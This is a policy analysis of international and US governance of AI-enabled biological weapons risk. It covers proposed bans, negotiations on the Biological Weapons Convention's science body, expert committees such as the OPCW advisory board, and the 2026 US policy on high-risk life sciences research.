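James Lewis, who writes on technology policy for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, argues that it is too early to call for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons. He wrote this just after researchers announced the AI-designed bacteriophages, about a year before Amodei's speech. He thinks an agreement could take one of two forms.

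The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among states to limit missile exports, uses performance thresholds based on a missile's range and payload. Lewis thinks nobody understands AI well enough to write lasting thresholds for it. He suspects that blanket bans appeal to commentators because such bans spare them the work of identifying the actual risks.

The difficulty of measuring what a model can do is a strong objection to duties on companies. A model's abilities cannot be measured the way a missile's range can, and existing tests give different impressions of the same abilities. Chatbots helped novices far more on written questions than in the laboratory, so a threshold based on a written test would cover models that a threshold based on a laboratory trial would not. A threshold written into a treaty could also be out of date before enough states had ratified it. Governments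 could reduce this problem by putting only the duty to test into the treaty and leaving the thresholds to a technical body that can revise them.

The objection is much weaker against a ban based on purpose. The BWC has no performance thresholds, and the specimen clause would not need them either, because a state can promise not to make weapons with a model without knowing how capable the model is.

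The other possible form Lewis describes is a general political commitment not to use AI in research to develop advanced biological weapons, which is close to Amodei's ban. Lewis does not object to the wording, but he thinks the commitment would need the support of the presidents of China, Russia and the United States, which he considers unlikely. Amodei, who leads a company, made his request at the United Nations. Lewis argues that the United Nations is the wrong place to start because large meetings make agreement harder, and that company leaders should not sit as equals with states.

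Part of this diagnosis is out of date. Lewis wrote that the US administration preferred to focus on trade and business, but by September 2026 AI risk was on the agenda of a presidential summit. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks of AI, even as they compete over chips and supply chains.

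Lewis also doubts that AI changes much. He writes that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and that AI does not make them easier to use. He supports this by claiming, wrongly, that nobody has used one outside "a salad bar and a subway car". Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters carrying anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The danger of infecting their own side deters most governments, but it would matter less to a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible, regardless of who they were.

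He prefers amending existing non-proliferation agreements and thinks the world may never need one specifically for AI. This is persuasive for the basic prohibition, since the BWC already contains it. But amending the BWC would still mean negotiating with the same governments, so it would face the political obstacles he describes.

### The argument that rivals would cheat

A Plebe's Site calls Amodei's hope "national suicide". It argues that China wants to replace the United States as the leading power and would ignore the ban while Americans obeyed it. Unlike a nuclear test, which is easy to detect from abroad, AI work can take place on computers cut off from the internet, so the United States might learn of a violation only when somebody used the weapon. Lewis thinks China might negotiate to slow American progress, and recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China proposed limits that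 covered US weapons but not its own.

The fear of cheating has a precedent in the Soviet Union, which helped negotiate the BWC and then violated it by running a large secret weapons programme. Detecting a similar programme that used AI would depend on verification, and a signature alone is unlikely to stop a government that has decided to cheat.

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would take away no weapon that the United States is otherwise free to build, even if China broke a matching promise. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the BWC existed and without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Under the ban, it could still study dangerous germs for defence, develop vaccines and train more capable models. A limit on the speed of AI development would be different, because a country that kept to the limit could fall behind one that did not. Amodei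 expected such a limit to be "very difficult" to agree on because of the military incentives to move ahead.

The best argument for starting with a narrow ban is that it would require little of states that comply with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), mainly because they have already accepted nearly everything in it. A government that is secretly breaking the BWC could sign the ban as easily as an honest one. The benefits would have to come from bringing in states outside the BWC, clarifying criminal law on design work, or using the ban as a first step toward duties on companies.

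A ban would still have drawbacks. A state could use the new text to make accusations against a rival's biodefence laboratories, as Russia did with the BWC in 2022, and it might find more ambiguous material to quote in AI records. Governments might also treat a signed ban as proof that they had dealt with the problem. If that delayed safeguards on models or on the sale of synthetic DNA, the ban could leave people less safe.

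### How governments responded

Members of the Security Council disagreed about international rules for AI in general. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said bodies like the Council should share good practice and not set up "a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), France called for an international framework to regulate AI, and Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave public protection to technology companies. Neither newspaper reports a direct answer from any government to the request for a ban on AI-made biological weapons.

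The US position does not strictly exclude such a ban. Kratsios objected to global regulation, but a promise not to make weapons does not require a regulator. Trump's main complaint was that new rules would let China overtake the United States, and he repeated it before a dinner with Amodei on 27 September, according to The Business Times' *Trump confirms meeting with Anthropic’s Amodei, repeats dismissal of AI fears*. A ban limited to weapons would not slow American companies, but duties to test models might. The administration is therefore most likely to resist testing duties, the part of the idea that would add most to existing law.

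Chinese officials had reason to be suspicious of any proposal from Amodei, because he had asked Washington in a September essay to keep advanced chips from China. A foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Neither response rejected the biological weapons ban.

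American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September, before the two presidents met. The countries had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, which Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* calls the first of their kind and which ended without significant results, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes the September talks as the first. The September talks were part of consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave examples of the risks discussed that included uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups but did not include biological weapons, as Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) reports.

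The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* had pressed for more. Published on 24 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, it urged the two presidents to start filling what it called a leadership vacuum on AI, especially with respect to biological weapons. The next day, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, named after Trump's preferred term for the technology, and would open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November.

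The White House text on the US-China channel for AI incidents does not name the agencies that will run the channel or the incidents that would justify using it, according to Arab48. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that it also sets no starting date and does not settle what information each side would share. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China announced the same dialogue and channel as part of an eight-point consensus. The terms reported from the two capitals include no ban and do not mention biology.

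The channel could still be useful in a biological emergency. If a company in one country found that someone in the other country was using its model to plan an attack, the two governments would need a quick way to exchange the details. But they would first have to agree that this counts as an AI incident, and Trump has shown little interest in openness. When he spoke to reporters after the summit about sharing AI with China, he said, "I'm not looking to open it up," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

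Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI and drug control, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. The White House had not published an account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. Reports of what the Chinese account said about AI do not mention biological weapons, and it is unclear whether the dialogue round due by November took place.

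Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, and on 19 November the three presidents issued a joint declaration. Lewis had thought a political commitment on AI and biological weapons would need the support of all three. The full text, in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, covering reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, the limits of the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction, and nuclear war. The presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but the declaration does not mention AI or biological weapons.

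## International expert committees

If a treaty left an expert body to set the technical thresholds for AI models, governments would have to decide who appoints the experts, what evidence they may demand, how they reach decisions, whom they report to and whether their advice is binding. Diplomats in Geneva began negotiating these points in 2023 for a scientific body under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and have not finished.

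### What each kind of expert would contribute

A university group might build a biological design tool to predict which mutations would let influenza viruses escape existing vaccines. It might then want to publish the tool as an open-weight model and ask an international committee for advice.

The AI specialists would check how accurate the tool is and whether an AI agent could run it for someone without training. They would also know how to read the test results. A model can score badly because it refused many questions or because the testers gave it no software to work with. A biologist who had never run such a test might mistake the low score for evidence of safety.

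A virologist would judge whether a virus with the predicted mutations could still grow and spread, because a change that helps a virus escape antibodies can weaken it in other ways. The virologist could also say how much of the information is already in published papers.

Health-security specialists study how governments detect and contain outbreaks. They would ask whether vaccine makers could act on the predictions in time, and what hospitals could do if someone used the tool to cause harm. The case for publishing is stronger if vaccine makers can update a vaccine in three months than if they need a year.

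The bioethicist would consider who bears the risk and who benefits. If the committee advised the group to share the tool only with approved laboratories, scientists in poorer countries might lose access to it while people there remained exposed to any pandemic it helped to cause. Bioethicists could also help decide what counts as dual-use research of concern, because experiments can't settle that question.

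These experts might agree on every fact and still give different advice, so a committee needs a way to record disagreement. A published minority opinion would often be more useful to governments than a vague statement that everyone could accept.

### Conflicts of interest

The people who know the most about a leading AI model usually work for the company that built it. An employee on the committee could explain what the company's tests measured, but the employer gains if the committee finds its model safe, and may also gain if the committee finds a competitor's open-weight model dangerous. Virologists who run the research under review understand it better than outsiders, but they may need a favourable opinion to keep their grants. Staff of biosecurity organisations can have the opposite bias, because donors pay them to reduce a risk and may lose interest if it turns out to be small.

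If the rules excluded every expert with a conflict of interest, the committee might not understand much of its evidence. It would be better to let these experts testify and answer questions, then leave while the others reach a conclusion. This is workable when the committee is reviewing one model or one laboratory. It is harder when the committee is setting a general threshold for dangerous ability, because the threshold affects every developer, and many of the qualified AI specialists have worked for a developer or depend on one for access to models.

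The experts on the proposed BWC body would serve as individuals, and the draft text covers declarations of conflicts of interest. CBW Events reports that in August 2026 delegates asked what would happen to an expert who left something out of a declaration, and whether the nominating state would be at fault, but settled neither point. Richard Guthrie, who writes the reports and has sat on advisory committees, comments that a false declaration can ruin an expert's reputation and put future posts and funding at risk. That risk should deter an independent academic, but would do less to deter a scientist with an undisclosed role in a military laboratory, whose government may want the role kept secret and may also control the scientist's next job.

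In another part of the same negotiation, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes a steering group of 20 states to recommend projects for international cooperation in biology. It sets a firmer rule, that members should stay out of discussions of projects their own country has submitted. But the draft would also invite any company that gives at least 20% of the project fund's target to observe the group, with the right to speak. An AI company could in effect pay to speak, but not vote, in a body that helps decide which biology projects receive money. In August 2026, delegates were still arguing about the role of donors.

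### The scientific body proposed for the BWC

BWC parties hold a review conference about every five years, a long interval given how quickly AI develops. In 2022, the Ninth Review Conference decided to develop a mechanism to review scientific developments and advise the parties between conferences. It gave the task to a Working Group open to all parties, which also covers subjects such as verification and national laws.

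Proposals for an expert body under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) followed two basic designs. The first was a body to which every party could send an expert. Small states would have a say in it, and its findings would be hard to dismiss as the opinion of a few rich countries, but a group of up to 189 experts is badly suited to writing a technical report. The second was a small committee, which could work faster but might not have the trust of states without a member on it. In a hybrid design, the open body gathers and discusses information on a topic, and a committee of limited size then considers it further. One of the studies behind this idea is *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the BWC*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

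The negotiators are now drafting a hybrid, with an open Review Group and a small Reporting Committee. Many of the details appear in the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript of a meeting on 18 August 2026 that the UN does not treat as an official record. The Review Group would meet in Geneva for four days a year to discuss topics assigned by the Review Conference and any others the parties approved. Each year it would choose a chair and two vice-chairs from its members. The Review Conference would name up to ten reserve experts and decide every five years whether to renew the whole arrangement. Delegates also agreed in August that the body could create temporary working groups, which would be the natural place for a detailed study of AI.

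Under the wording discussed that day, the experts would monitor and assess relevant science and report on it to the parties "upon their request", but they would have no right to demand anything from a company or a laboratory. That may not matter for much of biology, since scientists publish their results. But AI companies hold the most useful evidence about their own models, such as full pre-release test results and the user records behind Anthropic's five cases. A committee that could read only what companies chose to publish would find it hard to check the companies' claims.

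Delegations still disagreed over the choice of experts. Niger asked for a membership "reflecting equitable geographical representation", saying that the earlier wording promised only a best effort. Many delegations supported the change, and several also wanted a reference to gender balance. The United States preferred no such language and was the only delegation that would not join a consensus. A committee with hardly any members from Africa or Latin America would struggle to persuade governments there that limits on AI tools were in their interest.

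Delegates also argued about how often the experts should report. Russia, Cuba and Iran wanted the reports to go to the five-yearly Review Conference. The United Kingdom replied that a body meant to advise on emerging science would lose much of its value if it held five annual reports for one meeting. The United States proposed annual reports to the yearly Meeting of States Parties, but Russia objected because that meeting's powers are in dispute. A smaller group resolved the matter the next day by agreeing that the Review Group would report to the parties every year and the Review Conference would receive a compilation covering all five years.

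### The trial in Trieste

Scientists tried out the hybrid design, with AI as the subject, while diplomats were still discussing it. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, organised two meetings in coordination with the US National Academies. The first, held online in November 2023, served as the large open group. For the second, held in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024, the organisers invited 38 participants from 32 countries to act as the small committee.

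The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) describes how participants heard three briefings, split into two groups and agreed on a report. They identified AI-enabled protein design as immediately relevant to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), because tools that help design medicines might also help design toxic proteins. They thought a temporary working group with experts in virology, microbiology, biochemistry and AI models could study this. They also suggested a primer on AI for BWC delegates and a standing agenda item on the subject.

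The participants' list for the working group did not include bioethicists or health-security specialists. That is reasonable for a technical study of protein design. But the participants also listed codes of conduct and fair access to AI for all regions as possible later topics, and biochemists have no special authority on those.

The meeting did not try to make recommendations, so it avoided the hardest part of a real committee's work. People can agree on a list of risks and benefits without agreeing on what to do about them. For example, the report says that AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by spreading information, but also that it could widen it. It explains that the discussion behind the first point left out the cost of equipment and expertise. A committee advising on whether to fund AI tools for poorer countries would have to judge which effect was likely to be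 larger.

Many of the issues raised in Trieste had already come up at the November meeting. The InterAcademy Partnership sees this as a sign of how broad and complex the subject is. It could also indicate a problem with the hybrid design, since the first meeting was supposed to narrow the questions for the second. If the open group forwards everything it has discussed, the small committee may spend its few days repeating the same discussions.

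The organisers judged their trial a success. It showed that a neutral host could bring together experts from all five UN regional groups and get them to agree on a text in two days. It was a weaker test of how such experts would behave under political pressure, because everyone came by invitation, nobody could attribute remarks to a named person afterwards, and no government had to approve the text.

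The report also shows how quickly advice on AI can become outdated. It listed as a limitation that protein design tools did not scale up to more complex systems such as viruses. Nineteen months later, researchers announced the bacteriophages with AI-generated genomes. They had used a different kind of model, so the statement about protein tools was not wrong, but a delegate who still relied on it would have underestimated what AI could do. If the committee had reported only to review conferences, the delegate would have had to wait until 2027 for an update.

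### The consensus rule

The Working Group decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects. Most delegations broadly support the direction of the draft report. According to CBW Events, Iran and Russia had raised objections in the sessions before August, and the US position on the choice of experts shows that other delegations can object too.

The rule allows a delegation to withhold agreement on one point to gain something on another. At the 18 August meeting, Russia repeatedly declined to approve sentences that nobody else opposed, including the one about reserve experts. It said it would approve them when others approved a separate paragraph, which seems, from the chair's replies, to have been about consensus. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, reminded delegates that they had only eight days of negotiation left.

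A related dispute is whether the new bodies would themselves have to work by consensus. Meyer set this question aside in August because opinions were too far apart. If most members of the Reporting Committee concluded that a certain kind of AI agent gives substantial help to trained virologists, a strict consensus rule would let one member keep that finding out of the report. Governments reading it would not learn that most of the committee had accepted the finding. The experts are supposed to be independent, but a government that disliked the finding could pressure the member it had nominated.

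There are still good reasons to require consensus. It protects small states from being outvoted by larger blocs, and the BWC cannot make an outvoted state comply. A finding that American, Chinese, Russian and Iranian experts had all accepted would also carry unusual weight. One compromise would let a majority report factual findings, with dissents attached, and require consensus only for recommendations.

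### Transfer controls and Article X

The scientific body also depends on a dispute over export controls that long predates modern AI. When a government refuses to let a company export a fermenter, it can cite its promise in Article III of the BWC not to help anyone make biological weapons, while the country that wanted the fermenter for a vaccine plant can cite the promise of peaceful exchange in Article X.

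Importing countries want to be able to challenge such refusals. Exporting countries want to keep the final decision, because they would be responsible if the equipment ended up in a weapons programme. Some delegations also object to what they call unilateral coercive measures, mainly economic and trade sanctions. Guthrie thinks this is probably the hardest issue before the Working Group and says no text on it has ever pleased everyone.

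The 2022 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention asked for two mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for cooperation under Article X, and diplomats have drafted the decisions on them to mirror each other. A country that mainly wants better access to biotechnology has little reason to approve the scientific mechanism before it knows what the cooperation mechanism will offer. A dispute over export licences can therefore delay a committee that would study AI.

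Negotiators also disagree about funding. India recalled that they had first discussed funding cooperation projects from the parties' compulsory contributions, then moved to voluntary donations to gain consensus. In August the United States objected to accepting money from donors that are not parties to the treaty. That could exclude the European Union, and the Netherlands warned that it would probably not contribute on its own if the EU could not.

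India and Norway led small-group talks on transfers. In one United Nations transcript, a facilitator explains that the proposed language drew on earlier BWC review conferences and on Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which deals with trade and development. Delegates agreed on a main paragraph about restrictions and on one of its two sub-paragraphs. In *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, reports measurable progress on the scientific body but describes transfer controls as deeply contested.

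AI is likely to make the Article X dispute worse. If a company gives a powerful biological design tool only to users it has checked, a scientist in a country the company doesn't serve is in much the same position as a laboratory that cannot get an export licence. Participants in Trieste foresaw that people might regard controlled access as a limit on international cooperation. An expert committee that recommended such controls would be drawn into the dispute even if its reasons were purely technical. Its advice would be easier to accept if it also explained how a legitimate laboratory in any country could qualify for access.

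### What remains for the final session

The 2022 conference urged the Working Group to finish by the end of 2025. The group's December 2025 session ended without a final report, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records. The parties then added a session in February 2026 by shortening the planned August session by a week. By the end of August, delegates had approved 93.5% of the draft, formally or informally.

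That percentage makes the report seem more complete than it is. The remaining text includes some of the hardest questions, and all the approvals are provisional. If the parties do not adopt the whole report, no state is held to a paragraph it accepted earlier.

The tenth and last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. If delegates reach consensus there, their recommendations go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, which could create the two mechanisms. Meyer wants that conference to put some decisions into effect immediately, because otherwise they might have to wait for the next one in 2032. Even on the faster schedule, states would have to appoint experts before the Review Group could meet, so a first report before 2028 seems unlikely.

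Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about December but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that many states would pay for four more years of talks. He has heard individual delegates wonder about using another forum and suggests that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be an obvious choice. It has no equivalent of Article X, so states would not have to balance two mechanisms. But the Protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, so scientific advice under it would naturally concentrate on investigating alleged attacks and would not suit AI models that someone might misuse years before an attack.

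A more modest option in the 2025 draft would have the BWC's support office in Geneva collect the views of a varied group of scientists and organise panels, within its existing budget. This could give delegates some up-to-date information on AI without a new institution. The option would still need consensus, and a small office with no extra money could not run a serious programme of technical review.

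### The AIxBio Global Forum

Private organisations can bring experts together without the consent of 189 governments. A 2023 NTI report on AI and the life sciences recommended an international forum, and co-author Nicole Wheeler presented its results in Trieste. NTI's AIxBio Global Forum first met in April 2024. It has since set up a working group with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, on capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do).

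Model testing is a sensible subject for an international expert committee, because developers still choose their own tests. If specialists in the United States and China agreed on how to run a test and report refusals, outsiders could compare the results more fairly. The companies could use a common method without showing one another their models. They would need to be more careful with the test questions, because a detailed set about dangerous biology could help someone plan misuse.

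The Forum has no legal authority over AI companies, so it cannot make them submit to testing or open their records, and its 2025 statement is not binding. It also answers to NTI rather than to an assembly of states, so a government that disliked its conclusions could dismiss them as the opinion of people chosen by an American organisation. Concordia AI's involvement makes that objection less convincing, at least on evaluations.

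The Forum's work could still end up in law. A national regulator that needed a test for dangerous biological abilities might adopt one the Forum's experts had developed, and developers in that country would then have to use it. The Forum would first have to publish enough detail for a regulator to judge the method, and disclose the interests of the people who designed it.

### Proposals for multinational task forces

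The 2026 literature includes proposals for multinational task forces on AI and biosecurity. Judging by the name, these would probably be smaller and more practical than a UN committee. Officials and scientists from a few willing governments might compare warnings, rehearse emergency responses or advise a company that finds a dangerous ability in its model.

The main advantage of a task force would be access to secret information. Governments are unlikely to show intelligence reports to a group open to every BWC party, but they might show them to a few officials with security clearance. The task force could compare a company's report, such as Anthropic's on the chikungunya case, with what other countries knew about the same laboratory, and could ask the company for more information.

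Most countries that trust each other enough to do this are already allies. A task force of allies would probably leave out China, and with it a large part of the AI industry. If China and the United States both joined, each might share only what it was willing to let the other see. The task force could still help against terrorists, whom both governments want to stop, but it would learn little about state programmes.

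The founders would also have to decide how much of biology to cover. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that measures to strengthen the BWC must cover the full range of threats, including AI-enabled threats and threats to agriculture and materiel. A task force that dealt only with AI might be slow to notice an attack that used older methods. AI specialists could instead join an existing biosecurity group, which would also save the cost of a new secretariat.

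### The chemical weapons treaty's advisory board

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing scientific committee, which the BWC lacks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the treaty, which has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Its Scientific Advisory Board has 25 members, who serve as individuals. Governments nominate candidates, and the OPCW's head, the Director-General, appoints the members. Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, has been Director-General since July 2026.

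This way of choosing members avoids much of the argument in Geneva because one official can balance regions and specialities across the whole board, and the parties do not have to agree on every name. The BWC could not easily copy it because it has no Director-General. Its small support office works for the parties and has no comparable authority to choose among their candidates.

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board reports to the Director-General, who passes its advice on to the parties. When a subject needs extra expertise, the OPCW can form a temporary working group that includes outside experts, and it has one on AI. The Trieste participants envisioned this kind of group for protein design. Chemical and biological weapons also overlap as subjects, since toxins fall under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), and AI can help design both toxic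 chemicals and toxic proteins. BWC parties could use the OPCW group's work on AI before they have a body of their own, though it would not cover virus design.

The OPCW board's advice is not binding, but it has a better chance of changing practice than advice from a BWC committee would, because the OPCW has inspectors, a laboratory and a budget. If the board recommends a better way to analyse a sample, the organisation can try it and train its staff to use it. The same recommendation from a BWC committee would go to 189 governments, and each would decide separately whether to act.

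| Body | Members | Mandate | Access to confidential data | Power to bind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC science mechanism | An open Review Group with experts from any party, and a smaller Reporting Committee | Review science relevant to the BWC and advise the parties | No right to demand it in the mandate discussed in August 2026 | None | Under negotiation, with the last session due on 7–11 December 2026 |
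| AIxBio Global Forum | Experts whom NTI brings together | Reduce biological risks from AI, including through work on capability evaluations | Only what participants choose to share | None | Active since April 2024 |
| Multinational task forces | Probably officials and scientists from willing governments | Could share warnings and coordinate responses | Potentially wide, if governments and companies agree | Only through national law | Proposed |
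| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | 25 individuals, whom governments nominate and the Director-General appoints | Advise the Director-General on science relevant to the chemical treaty, including AI | No inspection powers of its own | None | In operation |

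## Committees that review research projects

The committees that can stop an experiment, and not only give advice about it, are in universities and in the agencies that fund research.

Whether a project is reviewed usually depends on what the researchers plan to do and who is paying. A scientist describes the plan on a form, and a committee at the university reads it. A national body may read it too if the risk is high. The local committee knows the laboratory and its staff, so it can judge whether they are ready for the work. But its members work for the institution that would receive the grant, and few of them know much about weapons programmes. A national body can compare proposals from many universities and consult intelligence agencies, but it sees only the proposals that are sent to it.

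Committees at both levels can ask for changes, such as a weakened strain or a better-sealed laboratory, and can advise against a project. Their power is mostly financial, because a university that ignores them may lose its grants.

### The dispute over H5N1 influenza

In 2011, research groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The groups wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which changes health agencies should watch for. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for both projects.

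The journals *Science* and *Nature* already had the papers when the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review them. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the main findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting in Geneva in February 2012, with both lead researchers present, and the participants favoured publishing in full after a delay. In March the NSABB reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, backing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to the journal, and granted one in April. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

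In *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014) call the review a partial success because somebody at least weighed the risks before publication, but they doubt that it changed the outcome much. They write that WHO distanced itself from any suggestion of a larger role in oversight and concentrated on "*ad hoc* solutions" to this one controversy. They think WHO lacks the resources and the will to govern research. The NSABB and WHO also faced accusations of conflicts of interest.

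The reviewers had little left to decide because the altered viruses already existed and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. No international body had authority over the experiment, which an American agency had funded in a Dutch laboratory. The Netherlands had some authority through its export law, and the United States had some through its grants. Smith and Kamradt-Scott conclude that governments should review research when they decide whether to fund it, since a funder can still change a project before there are results to dispute.

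### American policy since 2024

The United States had begun to do this during the dispute. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) set up regular review of federally funded work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Further policies followed, and *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces them back to the H5N1 papers. The government issued the last of them, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), on 6 May 2024, to take effect a year later.

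The 2024 policy had two categories. Research fell into Category 1 if it used a listed agent or toxin and researchers could reasonably expect it to have one of several listed outcomes. According to Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight*, the researcher had to flag such work in the grant proposal, and the funding agency decided whether it was Category 1. Category 2, according to the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*, covered dual-use research involving pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which are roughly germs that someone has made more capable of causing a pandemic. The policy encouraged but did not require universities to oversee in silico research that could produce a model able to design such a pathogen, or a new agent or toxin.

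On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, it also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The office missed that deadline by more than ten months.

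The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bears the date 20 July 2026. It drops the list of agents. Any biological agent can trigger it if the consequences for society could be serious and the research could have one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful;
- helping it escape immunity or a vaccine;
- making it resist treatment or avoid detection;
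- helping it survive or spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- re-creating an agent that has died out.

Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks one of these outcomes or has a substantial risk of reaching one. If research could reach one, an agency may fund it only after a federal review body has checked that it stays within the limits.

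Before applying for money, the lead researcher has to state in writing whether the project meets either description. If it might, the researcher and a university committee analyse its risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest. If a federal agency is considering the project, the researcher and committee also write a plan to reduce the risks, and the agency sends everything to the federal review body. That body has a target of 90 days to make a recommendation, and the agency then decides.

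This arrangement depends heavily on the researcher's initial judgement. The federal body may audit up to 25% of researchers' declarations that their work is outside the rules, which should catch some mistakes. Its official name is the "independent third-party review body", but the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. GAO, the congressional audit office, describes bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 that would instead create an independent board with power to approve the funding of high-risk research. The policy names more than a dozen fields from which the federal body should draw its members, including ethics, law enforcement and cybersecurity. AI is not among them, although the body may add other relevant fields.

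The policy applies mainly to institutions that take federal money, which must also report risky work that is privately funded. A company with no federal funding can ignore the policy, though doing so may hurt its chances of getting such funding later. No single federal law covers biosafety and biosecurity. Outside a programme for certain listed agents and toxins, there are no enforceable legal penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

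Research done entirely on a computer still does not require review. The 2026 policy does not prohibit it, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a US list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will convene officials from several agencies to monitor how AI and biology develop together. Because the group's task is to monitor the field, a university with doubts about a particular project would have to seek a decision elsewhere.

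In December 2026 the new system was still incomplete. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. In late November, Harvard Medical School still reported no NIH guidance in *Immediate*, its list of regulatory changes, and said that research NIH had flagged earlier was paused.

### A vaccine project under the American rules

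Suppose a team at an American university has an NIH grant to design a coronavirus vaccine that will keep working as the virus mutates. The team uses a biological design tool to predict which changes to the virus's surface would let it escape the antibodies of vaccinated people, and plans to build the most likely changes into the vaccine. This is a realistic use of AI. Walsh and Gronvall (2025), in *Virologist Opinions*, mention tools that predict escape by the COVID-19 virus as accurately as some laboratory methods.

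| Stage | Who reviews the project | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before computing | No committee has to approve the calculation. The lead researcher only states in the grant application whether the project falls under the 2026 policy. | The federal body may audit the statement. |
| Before ordering DNA | No research committee has to approve the purchase. The supplier screens the order. | The supplier can refuse the order. |
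| Before laboratory work | The university's biosafety committee looks at work with synthetic genetic material. If the virus might gain a listed property, the committee for high-risk research and the federal body review the project too. | The committees can demand changes, and the agency can refuse to pay. |
| Before publication | No government body has to approve the paper. Journal editors may choose to review it more strictly than usual. | The editors can reject it, but the team can post it elsewhere. |

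Whether the policy applies depends largely on what the grant application covers. If the application describes only predictions, the researcher can truthfully say the project falls outside the policy's definition, which covers research "with a biological agent". If it also describes making the predicted variants, the policy applies from the start, because escape from a vaccine is one of the seven outcomes. Rebuilding the live virus with those changes could well be research that no federal agency may fund. The team might instead make only the surface protein, which would be enough for many vaccine studies. That work would probably fall outside the definition, because a part of a virus counts as a biological agent only if it can itself cause harm.

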